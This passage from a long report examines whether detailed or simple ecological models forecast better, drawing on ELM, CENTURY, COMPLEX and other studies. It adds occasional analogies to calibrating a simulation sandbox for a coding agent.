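The model calculates every flow from the current state variables, the weather and fixed parameters. Suppose a square metre holds 30 grams of carbon in live shoots. Photosynthesis adds 1.2 grams a day, while respiration removes 0.4, movement to the roots 0.3, grazing 0.2 and death 0.1. The net gain is 0.2 grams a day, so after a two-day step the shoots hold 30.4 grams. If the photosynthesis rate is 10% too high, the net gain becomes 0.32 grams a day, which is 60% too high. Feedbacks such as extra grazing on the extra shoots may reduce the error later, but only if the modellers have represented them correctly.

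ELM had about 180 state variables, 400 flows and 500 parameters, and took about 20 person-years to build and report. Van Dyne and Anway still called it "very much simplified".

### How well its outputs matched

Van Dyne and Anway compared six kinds of model output with field data: the live weight of two groups of grasses, the amount of litter, the weight of cattle under heavy grazing, the total weight of grasshoppers, the diet of the grasshopper mouse, and the carbon dioxide released by the soil. They called the match close for grasshoppers and reasonable for most of the mouse's diet, but gave no measure of fit for any of the six. They also showed the model's output for microbes and nitrogen, without field measurements for comparison.

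They gave numbers for only one comparison, the mouse's diet. The share of seeds in the model's diet was within three percentage points of the field data in every two-month period from January to October. In November and December it was 45%, against 16% in the field.

These tests are weaker than they may appear. ELM used the actual weather for the period it simulated, which would be unknown when forecasting next year's grass. None of the six comparisons shows whether the model correctly predicted the difference between two treatments, which was what its builders wanted to predict.

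In *Critical evaluation of systems analysis in ecosystems research and management* (edited by Arnold and de Wit, 1976), H. van Keulen explained why modellers of crops and grassland so often reported "reasonable agreement". Field samples of crop yield seldom have errors below 10%, so measured growth rates have errors of around 20%, and many different curves fit within that range. The litter measurements at Pawnee had large confidence intervals for a similar reason. Van Keulen added that feedbacks in a model can hide the effect of a wrong equation, and that many ecologists had so little data that they tested their models partly on the data they had used to build them.

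### The evaluations

Mitchell, Mayer and Downhower evaluated three of the five biome programs for the National Academy of Sciences and published their findings in *Science* in 1976. According to Aronova and colleagues, the findings were mostly about data. More than 95% of the researchers contacted had given data to the modelling teams, but had collected them "with no knowledge of the appropriate sampling procedures and data format". The programs had also planned central data banks that any scientist could use, but these largely failed. Researchers preferred to exchange data personally, common formats were missing or ignored, and some researchers did not want to release their data at all.

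An academy report on the American program, released in January 1975, had been harsher about the science. According to the news coverage that Aronova and colleagues quote, it said that the biome studies had gathered masses of data without establishing the causes and effects that would explain how ecosystems work. It also said that non-specialists would find the results of the predictive models almost impossible to use.

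Some of the modellers had reached a similar view earlier. In July 1973 George Innis, a systems analyst at the Grassland Biome, told the program's coordinating committee that all-encompassing models were "dead or near a dead end". He objected that such models explain an ecosystem by the interaction of its parts but don't explain the mechanism inside each part. Many biologists also believed that ecosystems have properties as wholes, and the modellers had found no way to include theories about these properties. Innis proposed a library of small submodels that people could test, revise and replace separately.

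Land managers had also made little use of the results. Donald Jameson, who coordinated the work at Pawnee, wrote in Arnold and de Wit's collection that no decision about grassland had yet been based specifically on the ecosystem studies, but also that the summary reports were still unfinished. Van Dyne and Anway were more positive, noting that people were already using early results in environmental impact statements, but they too said that full use was still to come.

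Forty years later, Del Grosso and Parton (2016), in *Five Decades of Ecosystem Model Development and Current Efforts to Address Contemporary Ecological Issues*, judged that ELM had been "too complex to use for practical management questions". William Parton had written ELM's abiotic submodel and later led the development of its simpler successor, so he knew the model first-hand but also had a stake in the alternative. Their judgement concerns ELM's practical use and doesn't imply that the model was inaccurate.

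### Separating the causes

ELM may have disappointed for reasons other than too much detail, because the biome programs had several other problems at the same time.

By mid-1973 the projects had nearly six million measurements, in 1,182 datasets of about 5,000 each, but modellers often couldn't combine them. The IBP's marine biologists had the same trouble. One of them, M. Dunbar, pointed out that converting milligrams of carbon per square metre per day into milligrams per cubic metre per year requires further information, which researchers often had not supplied.

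Poor organisation caused much of this. The teams adopted standard forms for their data only late in the program. Field biologists complained that they had become mere data collectors, and systems analysts complained that the data did not suit their models. If the modellers had first worked out which parameters mattered and then asked for measurements of those, the same budget might have produced a better model of the same size.

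However, better organisation would not have supplied the missing knowledge. Van Dyne and Anway say they used constants, such as a nominal death rate, for processes whose mechanisms were unknown. In *Predictive systems ecology*, Evans, Bithell and colleagues (2013) think this was the deeper fault. They say the ecologists of the 1960s tried to measure as many parameters as possible and used theory only to choose which curve to fit.

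Evans and colleagues also blame the computers of the time, which they say could not run the necessary models. This is only partly convincing for ELM, which could simulate two years in about seven minutes of machine time. But changing each of its 500 parameters once would have taken about 58 hours, and changing every pair about 600 days, so the modellers could not have searched thoroughly for parameters that interact. Software was a problem too. Van Keulen warned that in programs of more than 1,000 statements, mistakes are easy to make and hard to find, and that a second person could not realistically write the whole model again as a check.

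Size made all of these problems worse. In their own chapter, Arnold and de Wit argue that every purpose has an optimum number of state variables, and that a model with about a hundred is already very large. ELM had 180. They think the limit comes from the research effort available, rather than from the accumulating parameter errors in O'Neill's argument. Modellers include the most important variables first, so each new one takes attention away from variables that matter more.

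N. G. Seligman, in the same collection, compared two models of one arctic shrub. The first calculated growth directly from sunlight and the measured amount of green tissue, and its estimate of photosynthesis over the season was within about 5% of field measurements. The second simulated energy, water, nitrogen and the movement of sugars through the plant. It predicted the shrub's weight well early in the season but badly later on, which its developer attributed to missing hormonal control of growth. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model was unfinished and the first used inputs much closer to the quantity it predicted. Seligman also described a very detailed crop model, BACROS, whose hourly estimates of photosynthesis were usually within 10% of measurements, after years of experiments to determine its equations. So a very detailed model can be accurate, but the builders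 of a whole-ecosystem model could hardly do that much experimental work for every part.

We can't tell from ELM's history how much complexity itself was to blame. That would require running ELM and a simpler version of it with equally good data and comparing their errors. Ecologists later took this approach in experiments that deliberately varied model complexity.

### CENTURY, a simpler successor

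Parton and colleagues at Colorado State University then built a much smaller model, CENTURY, for a different purpose. Parton, Ojima and colleagues explain in *Development of Simplified Ecosystem Models for Applications in Earth System Studies* that they wanted to simulate changes in plant growth, nutrients and soil over 50 to 1,000 years and across large regions. They began with the data they could expect to find everywhere, such as monthly rainfall and temperature, soil texture and land use, and designed the model to need little else. It runs in monthly steps.

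CENTURY divides the organic matter in soil into three pools. In a typical temperate grassland, the active pool turns over in about 2 years, the slow pool in 20 and the passive pool in 1,000. If a pool receives no new material and decays at a constant rate, the share left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the turnover time. After ten years, less than 1% of the active pool would remain, compared with 61% of the slow pool and 99% of the passive one. A forecast for the next century therefore depends on the passive pool, which matters little for predicting next summer's grass.

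The simplification drew on detailed models in two ways, one of them conceptual. An earlier model, Phoenix, ran in steps of a fifth of a day and tracked bacteria and fungi separately. Parton and colleagues merged both, plus microbial products, into the active pool. They kept the most important difference between bacteria and fungi by using one growth efficiency for litter on the surface, where fungi do most of the decomposing, and another for litter in the soil, where bacteria do.

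The other way was numerical. The modellers needed to know how a month's rainfall affects decay, but decay depends on which days are wet. A month's rain in a single storm leaves the soil dry for weeks, while the same amount in ten showers keeps it damp. The existing data did not easily yield a monthly rule, so the team derived one by simulation:

1. They ran daily models of soil water, soil temperature and decay on 40 years of recorded weather.
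2. They added up the simulated daily decay for each month.
3. They fitted one curve through the monthly results, relating decay to the ratio of rainfall to potential evaporation.

CENTURY needs only the curve, but this simpler model was partly a product of the more complex ELM. Parton and colleagues cite the abiotic section of ELM as one of their sources for the daily soil models, and Del Grosso and Parton confirm that later models, including CENTURY, reused ELM's submodels for soil temperature, water and nutrients.

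Seligman describes a similar case in which the BACROS crop model supplied a single coefficient to a simpler model of dryland pasture:

*G* = *M* × *E* ÷ *E*₀

Here *G* is growth, *E* is the water the plants actually lose, *E*₀ is the amount they would lose with unlimited water, and *M* is the coefficient BACROS calculates for a given species and amount of sunlight. The pasture model came within 10% of the observed final yield, although it overestimated early growth and underestimated late growth. According to Seligman, this method works only if nothing in the simpler model materially changes the coefficient. If *M* also depended on soil moisture, the modellers would have to calculate it inside the pasture model.

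Sandbox developers could borrow the method, under the same condition. They could build a detailed simulation of a company's test servers, run it on a year of logs, and derive one curve showing how often tests time out at each level of load. The sandbox would then need only the curve. But if a new agent reruns every failed test ten times, it changes the load, and the developers would have to simulate the load as well.

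Parton and colleagues set most of CENTURY's parameters by fitting the model to 15 long-term laboratory incubations of soil with added plant material, and didn't change those parameters afterwards. This made the first field test fairly demanding, because parameters fitted to laboratory soil had to work for the grasslands of the US Great Plains. Simulated and observed soil carbon had an *r*² of 0.88 on sandy soils and 0.92 on medium and fine ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Parton and colleagues called the results adequate for soil carbon and excellent for average plant production.

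The team later built a more mechanistic grass submodel to follow growth from year to year. On a Colorado prairie with untreated, irrigated, fertilised, and both irrigated and fertilised plots, *r*² was 0.85. At a tallgrass site in Kansas, it was 0.60 for 1930 to 1968. In more recent Kansas data, the submodel also matched the average difference between burned and unburned land, but it was less accurate on year-to-year variation. The team had used data from both sites to develop the submodel, so these results show how well it fits known data rather than how well it forecasts. *r*² can also be high even when every prediction is too low, because it measures only how closely two series move together.

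CENTURY also failed some tests. It underestimated plant growth at grassland sites in Russia, and its first version could not predict how organic matter behaves in forest soils. That version also could not reproduce the observed ratio of carbon to nitrogen, which is 13 or 14 in silty soils and 10 or 11 in clay. Because the model had only three carbon pools, Parton and colleagues could trace part of the problem to the assumption that most passive carbon comes from the slow pool. When they made the active pool the main source and had the amount rise with clay content, the model reproduced the ratios.

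More detailed inputs improved some of CENTURY's outputs but not others. In simulations of north-eastern Colorado, average plant production was nearly the same with map squares of 2.5 and 4,000 square kilometres. But average soil carbon came out 14% too low when the squares grew from 1,500 to 4,000 square kilometres, because soil texture affects carbon nonlinearly and large squares average out variation in texture.

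Neither Parton and colleagues, in their account of CENTURY, nor Del Grosso and Parton, in their retrospective, report a test of ELM and CENTURY on the same forecasts. Such a test would be awkward to design because ELM simulated periods of up to five years, while CENTURY was built for decades and centuries. CENTURY's success therefore shows that a simple model can forecast soil carbon well, but not that ELM would have done worse.

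Researchers later restored some of the detail. In the late 1990s and 2000s, they built DayCent, a version of CENTURY that runs in daily steps, to estimate greenhouse gases from soil. Del Grosso and Parton report that DayCent supplies estimates for the official US inventory of greenhouse gases. Colorado State's ecology laboratory writes on its blog EcoPress (2025) that the guiding principle throughout was to keep the model as simple as possible without losing accuracy. Daily steps fit that principle if monthly steps are too coarse for the question.

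### The case for large models

Van Dyne never stopped supporting large models as a management tool. He argued in *Testing Management-Oriented Hypotheses with Simulation Models* (Van Dyne, 1978) that ecosystem-level models let people run management experiments on a computer and condense the results into a form agencies can use.

Woodmansee, Moore and colleagues (2021) defend the whole line of work from ELM to DayCent in *Five Decades of Modeling Supporting the Systems Ecology Paradigm*. They say the early models were used mainly to improve understanding, while current ones are widely used to make accurate predictions about the effects of climate change and land management. They still consider ecosystem models the best way to combine different kinds of knowledge into quantitative predictions that can be tested against observations.

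Much of this is true. Later models reused ELM's submodels, and Van Dyne and Anway say that building it exposed many gaps in what ecologists knew about grasslands. Aronova and colleagues add that the IBP trained almost 2,000 scientists in ecosystem studies and led to a network of long-term research sites that still exists, although its ecologists gave up modelling as their main focus. Seligman, writing in the 1970s, accepted that large models had made people notice neglected parts of grasslands but thought that this hardly justified the effort. The effort looks more worthwhile after fifty years of successor models. Still, these are mostly benefits for research, and the biome programs had promised prediction. If the early models were mainly meant to improve understanding, as Woodmansee and colleagues say, then credit for the later accurate predictions belongs largely to their successors.

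Evans and colleagues make a more direct case for detail in forecasting. They argue that very simple models are so far from real systems that data can rarely test them. Like Rastetter, they distrust statistical models for extrapolation, so they want forecasts for a changed climate to come from models of the underlying processes. They also dispute that errors must multiply as a model grows, because feedbacks can dampen errors in a model as they dampen disturbances in nature.

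Their best example is a forest model called ED. Researchers set its parameters with data from a single forest in Massachusetts, and its predictions of forest structure across the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada agreed well with surveys. It probably helped that foresters have long measured trees in many places, so ED's parameters were unusually well known. It probably also helped that its makers switched from simulating individual trees to simulating groups of similar ones so that the model could cover such a large area. This left ED with less detail than they could have included, but still with more mechanism than a statistical forecast.

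### Simulating all life

The Madingley model extends the ambition of the biome studies to ecosystems everywhere on Earth. Drew Purves, an ecologist at Microsoft's research centre in Cambridge, England, began it as a prototype. According to Yong's *Modeling All Life?*, it simulates the growth, feeding, migration and death of creatures, and the energy and nutrients that pass between them. Purves hoped to learn how the properties of whole ecosystems arise from the lives of the organisms in them.

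*Time to model all life on Earth* proposes using general ecosystem models to inform conservation decisions, much as climate models inform climate policy. Conservation decisions currently depend on scattered correlations, such as the finding that deforested landscapes tend to have fewer bird species. General ecosystem models could let policymakers base these decisions on how ecosystems work.

Madingley covers far more than ELM did but models each part in less detail. It sorts organisms into broad types rather than species, such as carnivores or herbivores and day-active or night-active animals, and simulates cohorts of similar individuals, such as a shoal of fish. This means its makers don't have to measure hundreds of parameters for every species at every site. But the model can't forecast what will happen to a particular species, which is often what a conservation agency wants to know.

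The comparison with climate models is the weakest part of the argument. As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, climate models are built on well-understood physical equations, and ecology has no equivalent. They also concede that ecosystem models are subject to equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A model like Madingley could therefore reproduce the world's broad patterns of life, such as the balance between plant-eaters and predators, and still wrongly predict what happens when people clear a forest. The most informative tests would compare its predictions with what happens after such a change.

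Climate scientists have run their models side by side since the 1970s. Zurell (2026) argues that biodiversity research needs the same kind of project, in which different models receive the same inputs and scenarios and report the same output variables. If the organisers also checked those outputs against later observations, they could test whether whole-ecosystem models forecast better than simple ones.

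## Controlled experiments on the complexity of ecological models

Famiglietti, Smallman and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal model complexity for terrestrial carbon cycle prediction*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that was missing for ELM. Their project, COMPLEX (COMPLexity EXperiment), compared models of how land ecosystems take up and release carbon. They expected models of intermediate complexity to forecast best. These models did forecast best across all runs combined, but not when the team excluded runs in which it had not fitted the model to any data.

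### How COMPLEX worked

The team wrote 16 versions of one carbon model, DALEC. All track carbon from photosynthesis into living plants, then into dead matter and back into the air. The simplest versions include only the core pools and flows. More detailed ones add features such as a water cycle or a rule that a plant grows a new leaf only if the leaf will capture more carbon than the plant uses to build and maintain it.

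The team ran every version at six sites, including forests in Finland and French Guiana and a savanna in Australia. Instruments on towers at these sites had measured carbon exchange between land and air for at least ten years. The team mainly forecast net ecosystem exchange, the balance between the carbon that plants take up and the carbon that plants and soil release. It also forecast leaf area index, the area of leaves above each square metre of ground.

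Three settings determined how well the data could pin down a model's parameters:

- **Measurements.** There were six options, which used different combinations of carbon exchange, leaf area and wood biomass. One option used no measurements at all.
- **Assumed error.** The team assumed one of four sizes of error in the measurements. A larger assumed error lets the parameters stray further from the data.
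- **Ecological rules.** The team switched a set of common-sense constraints on or off. One of them requires fresh litter to decay faster than the organic matter in soil.

The assumed error has no effect without measurements, so the first two settings give 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 combinations. The third setting doubles that to 42. Testing each combination with 16 models at six sites took 4,032 runs.

In each run, the team fitted the model to the first five years of data. They judged each candidate set of parameters *y* partly by how closely the model's outputs *M* matched the observations *O*, given the error σ of each observation:

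*p*(*O* | *y*) ∝ exp[−½ Σ ((*O*_n − *M*_n) ÷ σ_n)²]

They multiplied this by a prior probability, which encoded each parameter's allowed range and any ecological rules. A long random search then produced 400 plausible parameter sets. The team ran the model with these sets through the remaining years of the record, at least five at every site, and compared the spread of forecasts with the instruments' measurements. Like ELM, the models took the site's monthly weather as an input, so they did not have to forecast it.

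### Scoring overlap and measuring complexity

Common scores such as the average squared error compare one forecast number with one measured number. Famiglietti and colleagues compared two distributions, because their forecast was a spread of values and each measurement had an error of its own. For each month they sorted the forecasts into 50 bins, did the same for a bell curve around the measured value, and added up the overlap:

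overlap = Σ min(*p*_i, *q*_i)

Here *p*_i is the share of forecasts in bin *i* and *q*_i is the share of the bell curve in that bin. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A run's skill is its average score over all forecast months.

A model can score badly because its forecasts are centred on the wrong value or because their spread is wrong. Suppose the forecasts also form a bell curve. If this curve is as wide as the one for the measurement but its centre is off by two standard deviations, the overlap is 0.32. If the centre is exactly right but the curve is five times too wide, the overlap is 0.35, so the two errors lower the score by about the same amount. If the centre is off by the same two standard deviations and the curve is also five times too narrow, the overlap is only about 0.07.

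The team also measured complexity, using principal component analysis rather than a simple count of parameters, because two parameters that always rise and fall together are in effect one. The analysis finds the independent directions in which the 400 sets of parameters vary and ranks them by their share of the variance. A run's effective complexity is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

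For example, if a model has three uncorrelated parameters scaled to have the same spread, each direction accounts for a third of the variance and the effective complexity is 3. If two of the parameters instead have a correlation of 0.95, the three directions account for 65%, 33% and 2% of the variance, and the effective complexity is 2.

Effective complexity differs from the effective dimensions of Puy and colleagues, which count only parameters that influence the output. It also doesn't measure how far the parameters range. If better data halved the uncertainty of every parameter, each direction would hold the same share of the variance, so the effective complexity would not change. In practice, data narrowed some directions more than others, so runs with more data usually had lower effective complexity. The choice of model affected effective complexity much more than any other setting did.

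### What COMPLEX found

Across all 4,032 runs, skill rose with effective complexity, peaked at intermediate levels and then fell, for both carbon exchange and leaf area. In three runs at one French site, for example, a model with an effective complexity of 7 scored 0.15, one with 24 scored 0.44, and one with 39 scored 0.22. However, these runs also used different amounts of data, with the most for the simplest model and the least for the most complex.

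When Famiglietti and colleagues removed the runs without data, the decline at high complexity disappeared, and skill increased with complexity across the whole range. Judging by the numbers in the design, they removed only 192 runs, fewer than 5% of the total. So few runs could change the overall shape of the curve because a lack of data raises effective complexity, which concentrates these runs at the high end of the complexity range.

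COMPLEX shows that extra processes reduce skill when their parameters can take almost any value within wide limits, and tend to help when data narrow those values. It does not show that medium-sized models generally forecast best. Few modellers work with parameters as poorly constrained as those in the first case. Famiglietti and colleagues say that the large models used in climate research probably have better-informed parameters than their own least constrained runs, at least locally, but they doubt that those parameters remain accurate when applied across a whole region.

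The advantage of complex models also depended on which data the team used to fit them. Complex models fitted to carbon exchange forecast both carbon exchange and leaf area better than simple ones did. When fitted to leaf area and wood biomass, they forecast carbon exchange only slightly better, and when fitted to leaf area alone, they forecast leaf area better but not carbon exchange. When the models were not fitted to any data, the complex ones forecast both carbon exchange and leaf area worse than the simple ones did.

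Famiglietti and colleagues attribute this to what each measurement reflects. Carbon exchange depends on nearly every part of the model, whereas leaf area mainly provides information about the parts that deal with growth. Wood biomass may have looked less useful than it is, because most sites had only a few measurements and wood changes slowly over five years. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent of carbon exchange would be logs of whole sessions, in which users, tools and files all affect the outcome. Counts of timeouts would be more like leaf area. Different parameter settings can still fit whole-session logs equally well (equifinality), so a developer would want both kinds of data.

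The effect of complexity on skill also varied by site. At one site in Finland and one in France, skill rose until effective complexity reached about 10 and then levelled off, so most of the added detail did not help. In French Guiana, the most complex models did slightly worse than somewhat simpler ones even when the team used every kind of data. Skill also changed differently with complexity at the Finnish site and another French one, although both have the same type of forest. A developer who finds the right amount of detail for one customer's sandbox should therefore not assume it is right for another's.

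### How a simple model can "overfit"

Famiglietti and colleagues use "overfitting" and "underfitting" in an unusual way when they explain these results. In statistics, a model overfits when it has so many parameters that it reproduces accidents in the data, and underfits when it is too simple to capture the real pattern. They use the words this way in their introduction, but in their results they attribute the poor forecasts of low-complexity runs to overfitting and those of high-complexity runs to underfitting.

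The runs differ in how tightly the data determine the parameters. In a low-complexity run, plentiful data confine a few parameters to a narrow range. The model matches the five years used for fitting, but its forecasts are overconfident, because they are nearly identical to one another and wrong. In a high-complexity run with little data, the parameters are so poorly constrained that the model matches neither the past nor the future.

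A sandbox could produce overconfident forecasts in the same way. Suppose the company assumes that timeouts are the only cause of false test reports and estimates the timeout rate from a million commands. Both the estimate and the forecast will be very precise. But if impatient users cause half of all false reports, the forecast will be wrong, and its narrow range won't reflect the error.

This is the strongest evidence in COMPLEX against making a model too simple. Famiglietti and colleagues think overconfidence is a key reason the simplest runs performed differently when fitted to carbon exchange than when fitted only to leaf area. More data can't add a missing process, but it makes the forecast more precise, which makes the error look less likely. Some of the low score arises because the overlap measure heavily penalizes narrow forecasts, but the team also found poor performance at the extremes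 of complexity with two conventional scores. Marine ecologists had already warned about oversimplification in *Effect of complexity on marine ecosystem models* (Fulton, Smith and Johnson, 2003), which concluded that performance first improves and then declines as modellers add detail.

The 16 models in COMPLEX all belong to one family, and even the most detailed is simpler than most global vegetation models. Famiglietti and colleagues say the range they explored gives "universal insight" into how complexity relates to skill. That is too strong a claim for six sites and two forecast quantities, although the direction of the result agrees with bias-variance theory.

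Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend that model builders, who routinely test the effect of adding a component, also test the effect of removing one. They suggest judging both changes by whether they improve forecasts, and not only by how well the model fits past data.

### Comparing models that already exist

COMPLEX built its models for the experiment. Schwalm, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Divergence in land surface modeling*, instead examined 15 existing models of the kind used to represent soil and vegetation in climate simulations. Every model received the same weather, land-use history and carbon dioxide levels for 1901 to 2010, but their estimates of the carbon that the world's plants take up each year ranged from 91 to 185 billion tonnes, compared with a reference value of 117 billion.

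Schwalm and colleagues scored each model against field and satellite measurements of six quantities. They listed which processes and structures each model contained, and used random forests, a machine-learning method, to predict the scores from these lists. This let them estimate which features went with better scores.

Several omissions were linked to higher scores. Models without a separate store of carbohydrates in plants scored an average of 0.75 standard deviations higher on photosynthesis, leaf area and respiration. Scores on water loss were 0.88 standard deviations higher for models in which nitrogen did not limit photosynthesis, and 0.97 higher for models that took leaf area as given instead of calculating it. But a feature could help with one output and harm another. Models with a pool for underground litter did better on leaf area but worse on the net carbon balance than models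 without one.

Famiglietti and colleagues cite this study as a sign that global models face the same trade-off between complexity and skill. It's weaker evidence than their own experiment. Fifteen models are very few for separating the effects of many features, and a model that lacks a nitrogen limit may do well for some other reason. The scores also measure agreement with past observations, not forecast accuracy. Schwalm and colleagues suggest that modellers may have chosen the wrong thresholds, or used one threshold everywhere when the true value varies from place to place. They do not conclude that the omitted processes are unreal. If the thresholds are the problem, measuring them would be better than deleting the processes.

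Their study also contains a real example of compensating errors. On average, the models underestimated photosynthesis per unit of leaf area by 31%. Most also had too much leaf area, with global averages of up to 4.1 square metres of leaf per square metre of ground, against a reference value of 1.5. These errors can offset each other and produce a reasonable total for photosynthesis. Correcting only the leaf area would make that total too low in every model the team compared.

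Before the simulated history began, each model ran until its soils and plants reached a steady state. For the typical variable, differences between the models in that initial state explained about 90% of their differences at the end of the 110 years. A model that began with too much soil carbon generally finished with too much, whatever processes it included. The link was much weaker for water loss. The starting state of a simulation is therefore worth checking before adding processes to it. In a coding sandbox, that state is the repository and the half-finished work in it.

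### Interactions among grassland species

*Predicting species abundances in a grassland biodiversity experiment* (Clark, Turnbull and colleagues, 2020) tested models outside the range of conditions used to fit them, which neither of the studies above did. It used data from Jena, Germany, where researchers had sown plots with one to nine common plant species. The models predicted the biomass of each species in each plot from the previous year's biomass.

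The team wrote six models that differed in how they describe competition. One of the middle ones has this form:

log(*A*_t + 1) = β₀ + β_t + β₁ log(*A*_{t−1} + 1) + β₂ log(*B*_{t−1} + 1)

*A* is the biomass of the species being predicted, *B* is the total biomass of all the other species in the plot, and β_t adjusts for good and bad years. The coefficient β₁ describes how the species affects itself, and β₂ describes how the other species affect it. The simplest model leaves out the β₂ term. A more complex model replaces that term with eight, one for each of the other species. The most complex model adds eight more, so that each other species' effect can vary with the abundance of the species being predicted. Apart from the yearly adjustments, it has 18 parameters per species, compared with three in the equation above.

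Clark and colleagues fitted all six models twice. The first time, they used plots with one, two and nine species, so every plot in the experiment fell within the range of the data. The second time, they used only plots with one or two species, so the models had to extrapolate to plots with more species.

More complex models always did better on the data used to fit them. On other data, the three-parameter model was generally best, and its advantage was clearest when the models had to extrapolate. In a summary of the study, Clark notes that the complex models' performance "dropped sharply" on new data, while models of intermediate complexity always came close to the best. The complex models did better on new data when the fitting data covered the full range of mixtures.

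The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common shortcut for choosing a model, did not solve the problem. It scores a model on its fit to the data, with a penalty for each parameter, so that researchers can use all their data for fitting. But the AIC rankings resembled performance on the fitted data more than performance on new data. A penalty for size is therefore no substitute for testing a model on new data, ideally from the conditions in which people will use it.

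A company faces the same risk if it uses logs of sessions in which its agent used one or two tools to forecast sessions with nine. It could estimate a separate effect for every pair of tools, but many of those estimates would be based on only a few sessions. A single average effect for each additional available tool might forecast better, even though the tools differ.

These results come from one experiment with nine species, and all six models are regressions. None of them describes how plants compete for light or nitrogen, so the study is better evidence about the harm from extra coefficients than about the value of mechanisms. Catford and Clark (2026) argue in *Multiple Mechanisms Required to Predict Grass Community Composition* that predicting which grasses grow together takes more than one mechanism. A model can include several mechanisms and still have few free parameters if researchers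 can measure the mechanisms' parameters separately.

### When the correct model forecasts badly

A forecast can fail even when the model has the right structure. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) generated artificial population records from known equations and fitted those same equations to the records. They found that the resulting forecasts were worse than those of model-free methods, which assume no equation. These methods find past moments that resemble the present one and predict that what happened next will happen again.

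One of their four equations was the logistic map, a simple rule for a population that grows until it runs short of resources:

*N*_{t+1} = *r* *N*_t (1 − *N*_t ÷ *K*)

*N* is the population, *r* its growth rate and *K* the limit set by resources. With *r* = 3.7 and *K* = 1, the population is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in starting size grow rapidly. Populations that start at 0.30 and 0.31 reach about 0.74 and 0.40 after eight steps.

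Chaos makes the growth rate, *r*, hard to estimate. Hartig and Dormann (2013) explain in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?* that even the correct value of *r* soon produces a path unrelated to the observed one, because no one knows the starting population exactly. The forecast and the outcome then behave like two independent draws from the same distribution. If each has variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ², so the typical error is 1.41σ, whereas predicting the average population every time gives an error of only σ. A standard fit to the whole record therefore favours a wrong, lower value of *r* that makes the population settle down, and treats the remaining fluctuations as measurement error.

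Hartig and Dormann divided the 50 observations used for fitting into ten stretches of five and estimated a new starting population for each stretch, so that the paths had no time to diverge. This simple change nearly eliminated the bias in *r*. The refitted model's forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. Over short periods, the refitted model also had smaller errors than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods.

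At least for this equation, the reply answers the claim that model-free methods are inherently superior. Hartig and Dormann tested only one of the four models, though they expect the remedy to work for the other three, and they did not run the model-free methods themselves. Their result also depends on knowing the right equation. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* points out that in real ecosystems the model usually differs from the true dynamics, which Perretti and colleagues call "the true model myth". The paper still argues for fitted equations, because researchers can check whether such a model is likely to fail and can use simulation to estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts. It argues that model-free methods give no comparable indication of how reliable their forecasts are.

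This dispute shows that a correct structure is not enough for a good forecast, and that the fitting method can determine which forecast is more accurate. It isn't evidence that complex models fail, because the logistic map has very few parameters. A developer who adjusts a sandbox until it reproduces particular real sessions step by step may have a similar problem. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can diverge after a single different command, so matching the rates of events across many sessions would often be a fairer test than matching the order of events in one.

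Model-free methods have also had some success outside simulations. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), George Sugihara's team used one to forecast the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method did. The method used sea surface temperature, which helps to predict salmon numbers even though the two have no simple correlation. However, this result covers only one year.

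Schindler (2015) thinks this pattern is general for short-term forecasts in ecology. The best forecasting models usually contain no mechanisms, and researchers who select models by how well they fit past data often end up with more mechanistic detail than forecasting performance justifies. But Schindler warns that changes in climate and land use are altering the statistical relationships these forecasts depend on, such as the link between rainfall and river flow.

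### Scoring different models on the same future data

Researchers in all these experiments already had the data they were trying to predict. Forecasting challenges remove that advantage. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative runs one with data from NEON, a network of American field sites. Teams submit forecasts before anyone takes the measurements, and the organisers score simple and complex models on the same observations, alongside baselines such as the last observed value and the average for the time of year.

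Disease forecasters have used a similar format, and their results don't favour one type of model. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared how well 14 models forecast hospital cases 7 and 14 days ahead, using a wide range of artificial epidemics generated by a detailed simulation of COVID-19. Some models extended recent trends, others used more elaborate statistics, and others represented how infections spread. No model was consistently the best, and each was the best at some point and the worst at another. According to the paper, the pandemic's forecast hubs, which collected predictions from many teams, had similar findings. A developer who compares two sandboxes after a single release could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

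### Forecasting under new conditions

Most of these experiments can't test the usual argument for mechanistic detail, which is that it will help when conditions change. COMPLEX fitted each model to five years at a site and forecast the next few years at the same site. Hartig and Dormann generated their fitting and test data from the same equation with the same parameters. A forecast based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past can do well in such tests, so the tests give little information about how a model would perform if, for example, rainfall halved. Clark and colleagues did test extrapolation, but their complex models had no additional mechanisms that might have helped.

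In an experiment on a Wyoming prairie, researchers warmed some plots, raised the carbon dioxide on others, and did both on a third group. *Challenging terrestrial biosphere models with data from the long-term multifactor Prairie Heating* compared ten process-based models with the results. The models overestimated how much earlier leaves would grow in spring under warming. They also missed that extra carbon dioxide can lengthen the growing season by helping plants save water.

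The models had already failed in ordinary conditions, where their estimates of yearly plant growth above ground ranged from 31 to 390 grams of carbon per square metre. Some also predicted similar responses for different reasons, with plants more sensitive to drought in some models than in others. The comparison therefore revealed little about how well the models handle warming and carbon dioxide together. It shows that including a mechanism does not guarantee a good forecast under new conditions, but it did not compare detailed models with simpler ones.

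A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would fit a simple and a detailed version of a model to data from before a change, then score both versions' forecasts against data from after it, without refitting either. Ecologists may have to wait years for a suitable change or pay for a large field experiment. The company with the coding agent could run this test whenever a release gives the agent a new tool. It would need to save both sandboxes before each release and repeat the test over several releases, because one result could be luck.

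## Robots and vehicles tested in both simulation and reality

Roboticists can measure predictive validity directly by running the same agent in a simulator and in the physical room that the simulator copies. A robot's policy is the program that controls it, usually a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements.

### Robots that slid along walls

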